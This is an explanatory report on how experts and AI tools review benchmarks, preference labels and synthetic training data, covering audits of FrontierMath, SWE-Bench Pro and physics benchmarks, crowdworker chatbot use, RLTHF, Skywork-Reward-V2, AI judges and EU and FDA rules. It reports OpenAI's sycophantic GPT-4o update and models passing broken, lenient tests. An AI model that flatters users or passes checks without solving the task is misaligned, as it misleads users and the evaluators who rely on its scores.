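Writing problems from scratch did not prevent errors either. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. A month later, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

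Physicists found similar problems in their own field's benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty and graduate researchers audit six physics benchmarks. One of these, CMT-Benchmark, contains 50 questions written by specialists in condensed matter, the physics of solids and liquids. The auditors repaired 29 questions and excluded one.

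| Benchmark | Earlier experts | Problems that later reviewers found faulty |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Three developers screened each problem | At least 82 of 500 (16%) |
| FrontierMath | Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems | 147 of 350 (42%) |
| CMT-Benchmark | Physicists wrote the questions | 30 of 50 (60%) |

The percentages can't be used to rank the three groups of experts, because the reviewers used different standards and looked at different shares of each benchmark. The faults also varied in seriousness. A missing boundary condition in a physics question may not trouble a specialist who knows what the author meant. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the FrontierMath errors as "small but critical", and reports that correcting them raised scores for all models but left their ranking much the same. A developer could probably have used the old version to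 choose correctly between two models, but it would have misled them about how close AI had come to solving such problems.

### Why the second review found more

Experts both made and found these faults, so a lack of expertise can't be the whole explanation. The later reviewers had an advantage because capable models had already attempted the problems. When a strong model keeps giving an answer that differs from the official one, either may be wrong, and a reviewer who knows about the disagreement can examine that problem more closely than the hundreds of others.

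Ansari and colleagues used this method on four of their benchmarks, auditing only the questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. On the three benchmarks that draw on existing exercises and exams, the auditors traced 148 of 152 such questions to a faulty question or faulty marking, and the other four to mistakes by the model. One marking program gave no credit for a formula because the model had written it in a different but equivalent form.

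Searching only among a model's failures can't find a question where the model and the official answer are wrong in the same way. Excluding questions this way also tends to raise the model's score. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark by experts in many fields, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% of 202 questions to 79% of the 116 that the researchers kept. The score rose because there were fewer questions, while the number of correct answers fell slightly. If the excluded questions were all faulty, the higher score is fairer, but it depends heavily on the auditors' verdicts.

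OpenAI later compared reviewers who used AI with reviewers who worked more independently. The company had given up on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the 731 public problems in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents then investigated each flagged problem by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged problem and formed a view before they saw the AI's analysis.

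The researcher and the agents judged 200 problems broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers more often noticed tests too lenient to catch an incomplete solution. They listed this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The comparison suggests that people still added something to the AI review, but it can't show what the filter missed, because the engineers saw only the problems the filter flagged.

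OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The best models had passed 80.3% of the problems, so if 30% are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, perhaps because the tests were lenient or the models had seen the solutions in training. A faulty problem can therefore make a model look better as well as worse, and reviewers who examine only failures will mostly find the faults that make it look worse.

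### A warning that OpenAI overruled

Expert review improves finished work only if someone acts on the faults it finds. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's account of how the update passed review.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI had experienced staff talk with it at length, which it informally called "vibe checks". It also ran automatic evaluations and tried the model on a small number of users. For this update, the evaluations generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation that could have confirmed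 or dispelled their unease.

OpenAI had to choose between positive measurements and its testers' vague impression, and it released the update. It finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began withdrawing the update on Monday. OpenAI now calls the release "the wrong call" and says the testers had noticed a blind spot in its measurements. Users' approval in the trial was weak evidence against the testers, because users may like a flattering model and the update had added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. The trial therefore partly measured the same preference that training had rewarded.

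In this episode, experts noticed something that the measurements missed, but it doesn't show how far to trust such impressions. OpenAI doesn't say in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 70% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Only about 21% of the updates that made them uneasy would then have a serious fault. Cancelling every such update would be wasteful, but the risk would justify a delay to find out what was bothering the testers.

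In this case, a few days of questions might have turned "slightly off" into "agrees with everything", a claim OpenAI could have tested. The company has since said it will evaluate models for sycophancy before release and block a launch over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good.

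## Expert review of AI-generated data

The finished work an expert reviews may be training data for another model. A mistake in training data can turn up in many of the next model's answers, and so spread further than a mistake in a report, which harms the people who rely on that report. Models can now write every part of a preference dataset, and each part is prone to different errors.

| What the model writes | Fault that a reviewer should look for |
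|---|---|
| Prompts | Requests that no real user would make, and common ones that are missing |
| Answers | Confident errors and omissions |
| Labels | A steady preference for length or for the model's own style |
| Rubrics | A wrong or missing criterion, which affects every answer scored with it |

Sometimes an expert's work is only the source material for an automated review. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) automatically generated checklists from instructors' solutions to 238 business-school cases. An AI judge then used them to score models' answers to 615 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 88.4% with partial credit but met every criterion on only 49.6% of the questions. Some of those criteria may be optional in an open-ended analysis. Still, if a developer kept all these answers as training examples because of the high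 average, about half would lack something the instructor expected.

### AI text in human data

Developers who pay people for their own judgement may get a model's judgement instead, because annotators can paste the task into a chatbot. Researchers have measured this chatbot use mostly in writing tasks.

| Date | Platform | Task | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | Summarise a medical abstract | 33–46% of 46 summaries |
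| July 2023 | Prolific | Summarise a medical abstract | 33–35% of 168 summaries |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific | Answer a survey about drones | 8% of 50 people |
| July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | Answer a survey about drones | 83.7% of 49 people |

The June 2023 figures come from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), which trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from those people wrote before such chatbots existed. The figures are a range because the estimate depends on the confidence threshold for labeling a summary as ChatGPT's. With only 46 summaries, the true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 61%.

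A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, found a similar rate of AI use on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers. Among 720 more workers, asking them directly not to use a chatbot and showing the text as an image, so that they couldn't copy it, cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used AI was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 whose work showed clear signs of it, such as fragments of ChatGPT's web page, admitted it.

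The 2025 figures are from Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*. They recorded keystrokes and flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open question, or said they had used AI. They had no proof that any answer came from a chatbot. The tasks and methods differ from those of 2023, so the 8% doesn't show that AI use on Prolific has fallen. The gap between the two platforms is much more reliable, because both groups took the same survey. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

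Reducing AI use didn't guarantee good data. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, their lower-bound estimate of AI use fell to 27.5%, but 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question.

Whether AI help is a fault depends on what the developer wants. In the 2023 experiments, the AI-written summaries kept more of the essential keywords than the human ones (40.1% against 31.2%) but were also more alike. The help may be welcome if the developer wants good summaries, but it defeats the purpose of asking people what they think. In the drone survey, the suspected AI answers were longer and covered more themes, but 11.1% of them included a request for the operator to delete the person's data, compared with 29.6% of ordinary answers.

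None of these studies measured AI use in preference labels or among highly paid professionals. Most researchers rely on inspecting text to detect AI use, but a label is only a click and leaves no text to inspect. According to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers had noticed AI-generated responses. Most of the 44 judged by writing style, and only five had used an automatic detector.

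Undetected chatbot labels can also distort a later test of an AI judge. Suppose that 30% of the "human" labels come from a chatbot that always agrees with the judge, and that the judge agrees with the real annotators 65% of the time. The measured agreement will be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.65, or 75.5%, which overstates the judge's agreement with human annotators by 10.5 percentage points.

### Training repeatedly on model output

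Even a model that makes no mistakes can lose information when it learns from another model's output. Suppose that one in 1,000 expert answers mentions a rare drug interaction, and that a model learns this proportion exactly. If it writes 1,000 answers, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none will mention the interaction. If none does, a second model trained only on those answers can't learn about it. After five rounds of generating 1,000 answers and training a new model on them, the interaction will have disappeared in about 73% of cases.

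AI researchers call this kind of decline model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues described it in *Model Dementia* (2023). They trained a small language model repeatedly, each time on text generated by the previous version. It got worse at predicting real text, but much less so when they kept 10% of the original text in each round.

The decline also depends on whether new data replaces the old or joins it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked this out for linear regression, a method of fitting straight-line relationships to data. If each round's output replaces the previous data, the error that comes from noisy data after n rounds is n times as large as after one. If the data accumulates, the multiplier is

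1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds about 1.64. Language models are far more complicated, but the result explains why a developer should keep the original human data.

Verification deals with the errors in the new data. Let p be the share of generated items that are wrong. If a verifier accepts a share φ of the right items and ψ of the wrong ones, then

share of kept items that are right = (1 − p) × φ / ((1 − p) × φ + p × ψ)

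If 40% of the items are wrong, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, 73% of the accepted items are right, up from 60% before filtering. A verifier that accepts right and wrong items at the same rate doesn't improve that percentage, however strict it is.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) show in *Beyond Model Collapse* that a simple two-way classifier with enough filtered data can learn the correct rule if right labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering. With this verifier doing the filtering, that condition holds as long as fewer than 64% of the original items are wrong. They also found that imperfect verifiers could prevent the decline in performance in two practical tasks, computing properties of matrices and summarising news. The simple theory assumes that errors don't follow a pattern. A verifier that accepts every confident wrong answer about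 children's doses could meet the condition on average and still teach the model to get those doses wrong.

Verification can't add what the model left out. A reviewer who checks 1,000 answers may find nothing to reject, even if none of them mentions a rare interaction. To notice the gap, she has to compare the whole collection with the cases that come up in practice.

### RLTHF: people label the doubtful pairs

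Reviewing everything removes most of the savings from AI-generated data, so some developers send people only the items that seem most doubtful. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this with preference labels:

1. GPT-4o picks the better answer in every pair, using a short description of the task.
2. A reward model learns from those labels and scores both answers in each pair. Subtracting the rejected answer's score from the chosen one's gives a score gap.
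3. A program sorts the pairs by this gap and reverses the labels with the most negative gaps, where the reward model strongly contradicts GPT-4o.
4. People label the pairs just above those in the ranking.
5. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each repeated four times, and from the AI labels with larger gaps. Pairs in the doubtful middle stay out at first.
6. After several rounds, the latest reward model labels the whole dataset.

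Suppose GPT-4o chose answer A in two pairs. In the first, the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 0.5, so the gap is +1.5 and the label probably stays. In the second, it scores A at −0.5 and B at 1.5, so the gap is −2 and GPT-4o's choice conflicts with the pattern in its other labels.

Xu and colleagues ran the rounds on a random quarter of HH-RLHF, with labels for 4% of that quarter in each round. Six rounds used labels for 6% of the full dataset, or about 9,700 of 161,000 pairs. GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate, and the six rounds raised accuracy to 89.6%. On OpenAI's Reddit summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% of the labels.

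They then trained a small language model on each version of the labels and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare each trained model's answers with those of the starting model.

| Labels used in training | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o's, with 6–7% replaced at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF's | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Full "human" set | 55.7% | 60.2% |
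| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |

On these numbers, RLTHF matches the full set with 6–7% of the labels. Its lead of about two points is only slightly larger than chance could produce with 4,000 test prompts.

However, no people labelled anything for the experiment. When the method called for a human label, the researchers looked one up in a set they had already altered. They had trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those that didn't match its predictions, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those for the summaries. The "human" standard therefore came partly from a model, and building it required every original label.

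The changes also made the standard easier for a reward model to learn. The low agreement on HH-RLHF implies that even a perfect reward model could match only about 75% of the original labels. An accuracy near 90% is possible only because the researchers had removed many of the labels that a reward model can't predict. They argue that the reversals corrected more mistakes than they introduced, and the higher win rates in the table support this. But the same win rates show that 6–7% of the labels were enough to recover the quality of a cleaned dataset in a simulation, which is a narrower result than replacing 93% of an expert panel's work.

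The method could also reduce labeling time by less than it reduces the number of labels, because it deliberately picks hard pairs. If each takes a person three times as long as an average pair, labeling 6–7% of the pairs will take 18–21% of the time needed to label them all. Physicians disagree most about borderline answers, so one physician's verdict on each may not be enough.

The selection has one clear strength. In a test with the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds without human labels raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.7%. With human labels, accuracy reached 87.7%. The reward model couldn't correct GPT-4o mini's mistakes without new information.

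This method misses mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o always rates the more confident answer higher, the reward model learns to do the same. Those pairs will then have large positive gaps, so no person will review them.

### Skywork-Reward-V2: people guide the AI annotators

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined human and AI labelling on a much larger scale. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and trained their main reward models on 26 million of them. At five minutes a pair, labelling those 26 million pairs by hand would take over two million hours and cost about $67 million at the ordinary AI trainer's rate of $31 an hour.

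The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. For each pair, a language model noted details such as the type of task, how controversial it was and what a good answer would need. Annotators used these notes to verify a small set of pairs. They had to check facts with a search engine and run code with an AI assistant, but they made the final decision themselves.

These human-verified labels had two uses. They tested a reward model trained on AI labels, which showed where it was weak. They also served as examples for the language models that labelled more pairs. To find those pairs, a program searched for unverified ones that resembled the reward model's mistakes. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the correct choice, the program retrieved

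8 similar pairs if p ≤ 0.5, otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

A wrong prediction thus added eight similar pairs, a correct prediction with low confidence (p = 0.6) added four, and a correct prediction with high confidence (p = 0.9) added one. Several language models, given similar human-verified examples, then labelled the new pairs, and their votes were combined.

The second stage processed the tens of millions of remaining pairs without human reviewers. If the best reward model so far agreed with a pair's existing label, the label stayed. If not, the language models decided. The researchers also trained a separate reward model on only the human-verified labels and used it as another filter.

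Liu and colleagues compared labelling methods within the first round to see which part of the process mattered. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the language models human-verified examples of similar pairs improved on plain AI labelling by 0.9 points. Human labelling was more effective per label than guided AI labelling, but the models could label millions of pairs.

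But the people doing this curation had help from AI. A separate experiment, in which the same annotators worked on three comparable sets of pairs, measured how much that help contributed.

| What the annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | +0.4 |
| The AI-written notes as well | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | +3.2 |

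The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before relabelling, so the gain from unaided people could also be due to chance, but the full protocol's 2.8-point advantage is too large for that. Human labelling alone was almost as ineffective here as AI labelling alone, and the improvement came from people who could look things up and test them. Liu and colleagues don't separate the effect of search engines from that of AI assistants, or compare experts with lay annotators.

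The finished 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. Checking the data mattered as well as its scale. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't improve on the starting model. Benchmark accuracy is still only a proxy, as the HelpSteer3 results showed.

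The second stage has the same blind spot as RLTHF. A wrong label passes unseen if the reward model makes the same mistake.

### What a sample can prove

A developer can look for such blind spots by having experts review a random sample, including items that every model approved. If the true fault rate is f, the chance that the experts find no faults in 300 items is (1 − f)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 1%, so if they find none, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the items are faulty. In general, if experts find no faults in n items, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is about 3/n.

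The bound holds only if reviewers miss nothing. If they detect only 60% of faults, it rises to 3 / (300 × 0.6), or about 1.7%. The bound also applies only to the dataset as a whole. If 2% of the items concern children's doses, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Finding no faults in those six is consistent with a fault rate as high as 39%, so the developer should sample dangerous topics separately.

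When reviewers check every item, their false alarms matter too. The table shows 10,000 items, of which 5% are faulty. The reviewers detect 60% of the faulty items and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 475 | 775 |
| Kept | 200 | 9,025 | 9,225 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The reviewers flag 7.75% of the items, but only 39% of the flagged items are faulty. Of the items they keep, 2.2% are still faulty. Review more than halves the fault rate, from about 5% to 2.2%, but it also discards 475 sound items.

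A second, independent reviewer can help the developer either remove more faulty items or keep more sound ones, but not both. If the developer discards every item that either reviewer flags, the fault rate of the remaining items falls to 0.9%, but 926 sound items are lost. If the developer discards only the items that both flag, just 24 sound items are lost, but 3.3% of the remaining items are faulty. Discarding more makes sense for cheap AI-written prompts, but a reference answer that took an expert an hour to write is worth checking again before it is discarded.

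All of these calculations require the detection and false-alarm rates, which developers seldom know. Developers can estimate both by planting items known to be faulty and items known to be sound. If reviewers find 60 of 100 planted faults, the true detection rate probably lies between 50% and 70%.

The doubtful pairs that RLTHF selects cannot replace a random sample, because their error rate is a poor guide to the error rate in the rest of the data. Xu and colleagues also check some of the labels with the highest reward-model confidence, but this check covers less than 0.1% of the data. On HH-RLHF that is at most about 160 pairs, and finding no errors in 160 pairs would still be consistent with an error rate of 1.9%, or about 3,000 wrong labels in the full dataset.

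### Whether an AI judge can replace the expert

An AI judge can read every item, so sampling would be unnecessary if it judged as well as an expert. It comes close when it has a reference answer. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini and master's students in technical subjects, both using a reference answer, gave the same verdict on 91% to 95% of solutions to mathematical problems. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval also agreed with experts nearly as often as they agreed with one another, to within about five percentage points.

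Agreement was lower on labelling tasks that require professional interpretation. In *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave models the same written guidelines that experts had used to label six datasets in finance, biomedicine and law. GPT-4o, the best of the models, matched 67.8% of the experts' labels on average. It matched 82.2% when looking for clauses in contracts, but only 44.4% when deciding what function a passage served in a court's ruling. Using the majority label from five attempts raised the average by less than two percentage points. These models are now old, and the mismatches include any mistakes by the experts, so the figures are better evidence of how much tasks differ than of what current models can do.

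In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer AI judges on work that has no answer key. They asked 105 researchers to compare literature reviews, which survey what is known about a topic, in areas of AI the researchers knew. People wrote some of the reviews and nine AI systems wrote the others, but the researchers didn't know which were which. Two AI judges, one from Alibaba and one from DeepSeek, also compared reviews. The table shows how often a pair of judges picked the same review. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement.

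| Quality | AI judge and expert | Two experts | Two AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 58.6% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| Support for claims | 55.4% | 55.6% | 74.7% |
| Structure | 59.8% | 63.9% | 74.7% |
| Suggestions for research | 62.0% | 55.6% | 73.9% |
| Overall usefulness | 60.6% | 86.1% | 74.7% |

On overall usefulness, the experts agreed with one another far more than the AI judge agreed with them. The two AI judges agreed with each other 74.7% of the time, so they must have had preferences in common that the experts didn't share. Choosing judges from different developers, as Caban recommends, didn't prevent this.

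The other rows are weaker evidence against the AI judge. The experts barely agreed with one another on support for claims or on suggestions for research, so a judge could hardly have matched them consistently. On suggestions, the judge agreed with an expert slightly more often than two experts agreed with each other. Zhao and colleagues describe AI judges as failing on these qualities, but the low agreement among experts could equally mean that they had no common standard.

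The AI judge's largest error was ranking the human reviews too low. Experts ranked them first, and AI systems won only 23% of the decided comparisons against them, but the AI judge, from Alibaba, ranked them eighth out of ten. Among the nine AI systems, however, its ranking was almost identical to the experts', with a rank correlation of about 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). A developer could probably have used it to choose between two AI systems, but it would have misled them about whether AI reviews could replace human ones as training examples.

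Expert data can improve the judge. Zhao and colleagues gave it past comparisons with the experts' verdicts, along with research suggestions from the human-written reviews. The correlation between its overall ranking and the experts' rose from 0.47 to 0.79. However, the suggestions may have taught the judge to recognise and favour the human-written reviews, which would correct this error without making it better at judging new kinds of work. Experts will still have to supply new verdicts as topics and systems change.

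A small set of human labels can show when a language model judge is misleading. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) repeated published analyses of text, using labels from language models, and reached wrong statistical conclusions in 31% to 50% of cases. As few as 100 human labels protected against false discoveries better than elaborate corrections that used only model labels.

### What the rules require

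A developer can't apply any of these checks without knowing where each item came from, and "human-labelled" is too vague a description. Liu and colleagues count labels made with AI assistants as human annotation. In the RLTHF experiment, the "human" labels included tens of thousands that a program had reversed. Both papers disclose this, but a dataset with one column for the final label would not. A useful provenance record would contain, for every item:

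- the model and version that wrote it, and the source material
- the AI tools the reviewer used, and whether she saw the model's verdict before giving her own
- her original verdict, any later change and the reason for it

The EU's AI Act requires part of this for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 10, developers must document where the training data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, including medical devices.

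Article 53 separately requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content used in training. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's template for the summary includes a section on synthetic data, where developers state whether they used AI-generated data and which models produced it.

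Medical regulators pay more attention to who decides what is correct. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on software that detects abnormalities in medical images, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022). In it, the FDA recommends that manufacturers explain how they established the reference standard, the verdicts they test the software against. If clinicians supplied those verdicts, the manufacturer should report how many clinicians there were, their qualifications and how their readings were combined. The reference standard can also come from a biopsy or later examination, which avoids relying on opinion alone.

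These rules leave large gaps. Article 10 doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot unless it becomes part of a high-risk system, so most preference datasets fall outside it. The public summary describes sources in broad terms, and a developer can't declare AI text that annotators secretly pasted in. The FDA's guidance concerns the cases used to test a device, and a device with a careful test set may still have been trained on poorly labelled data. The members of a qualified panel can also all make the same mistake.

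None of the rules sets a minimum share of faults that reviewers must catch. A named physician who approves 200 AI-written answers in an hour leaves the same signature as one who spends a week on them. To tell the two reviews apart, the developer has to record how long each took and plant some dangerous answers among the 200.
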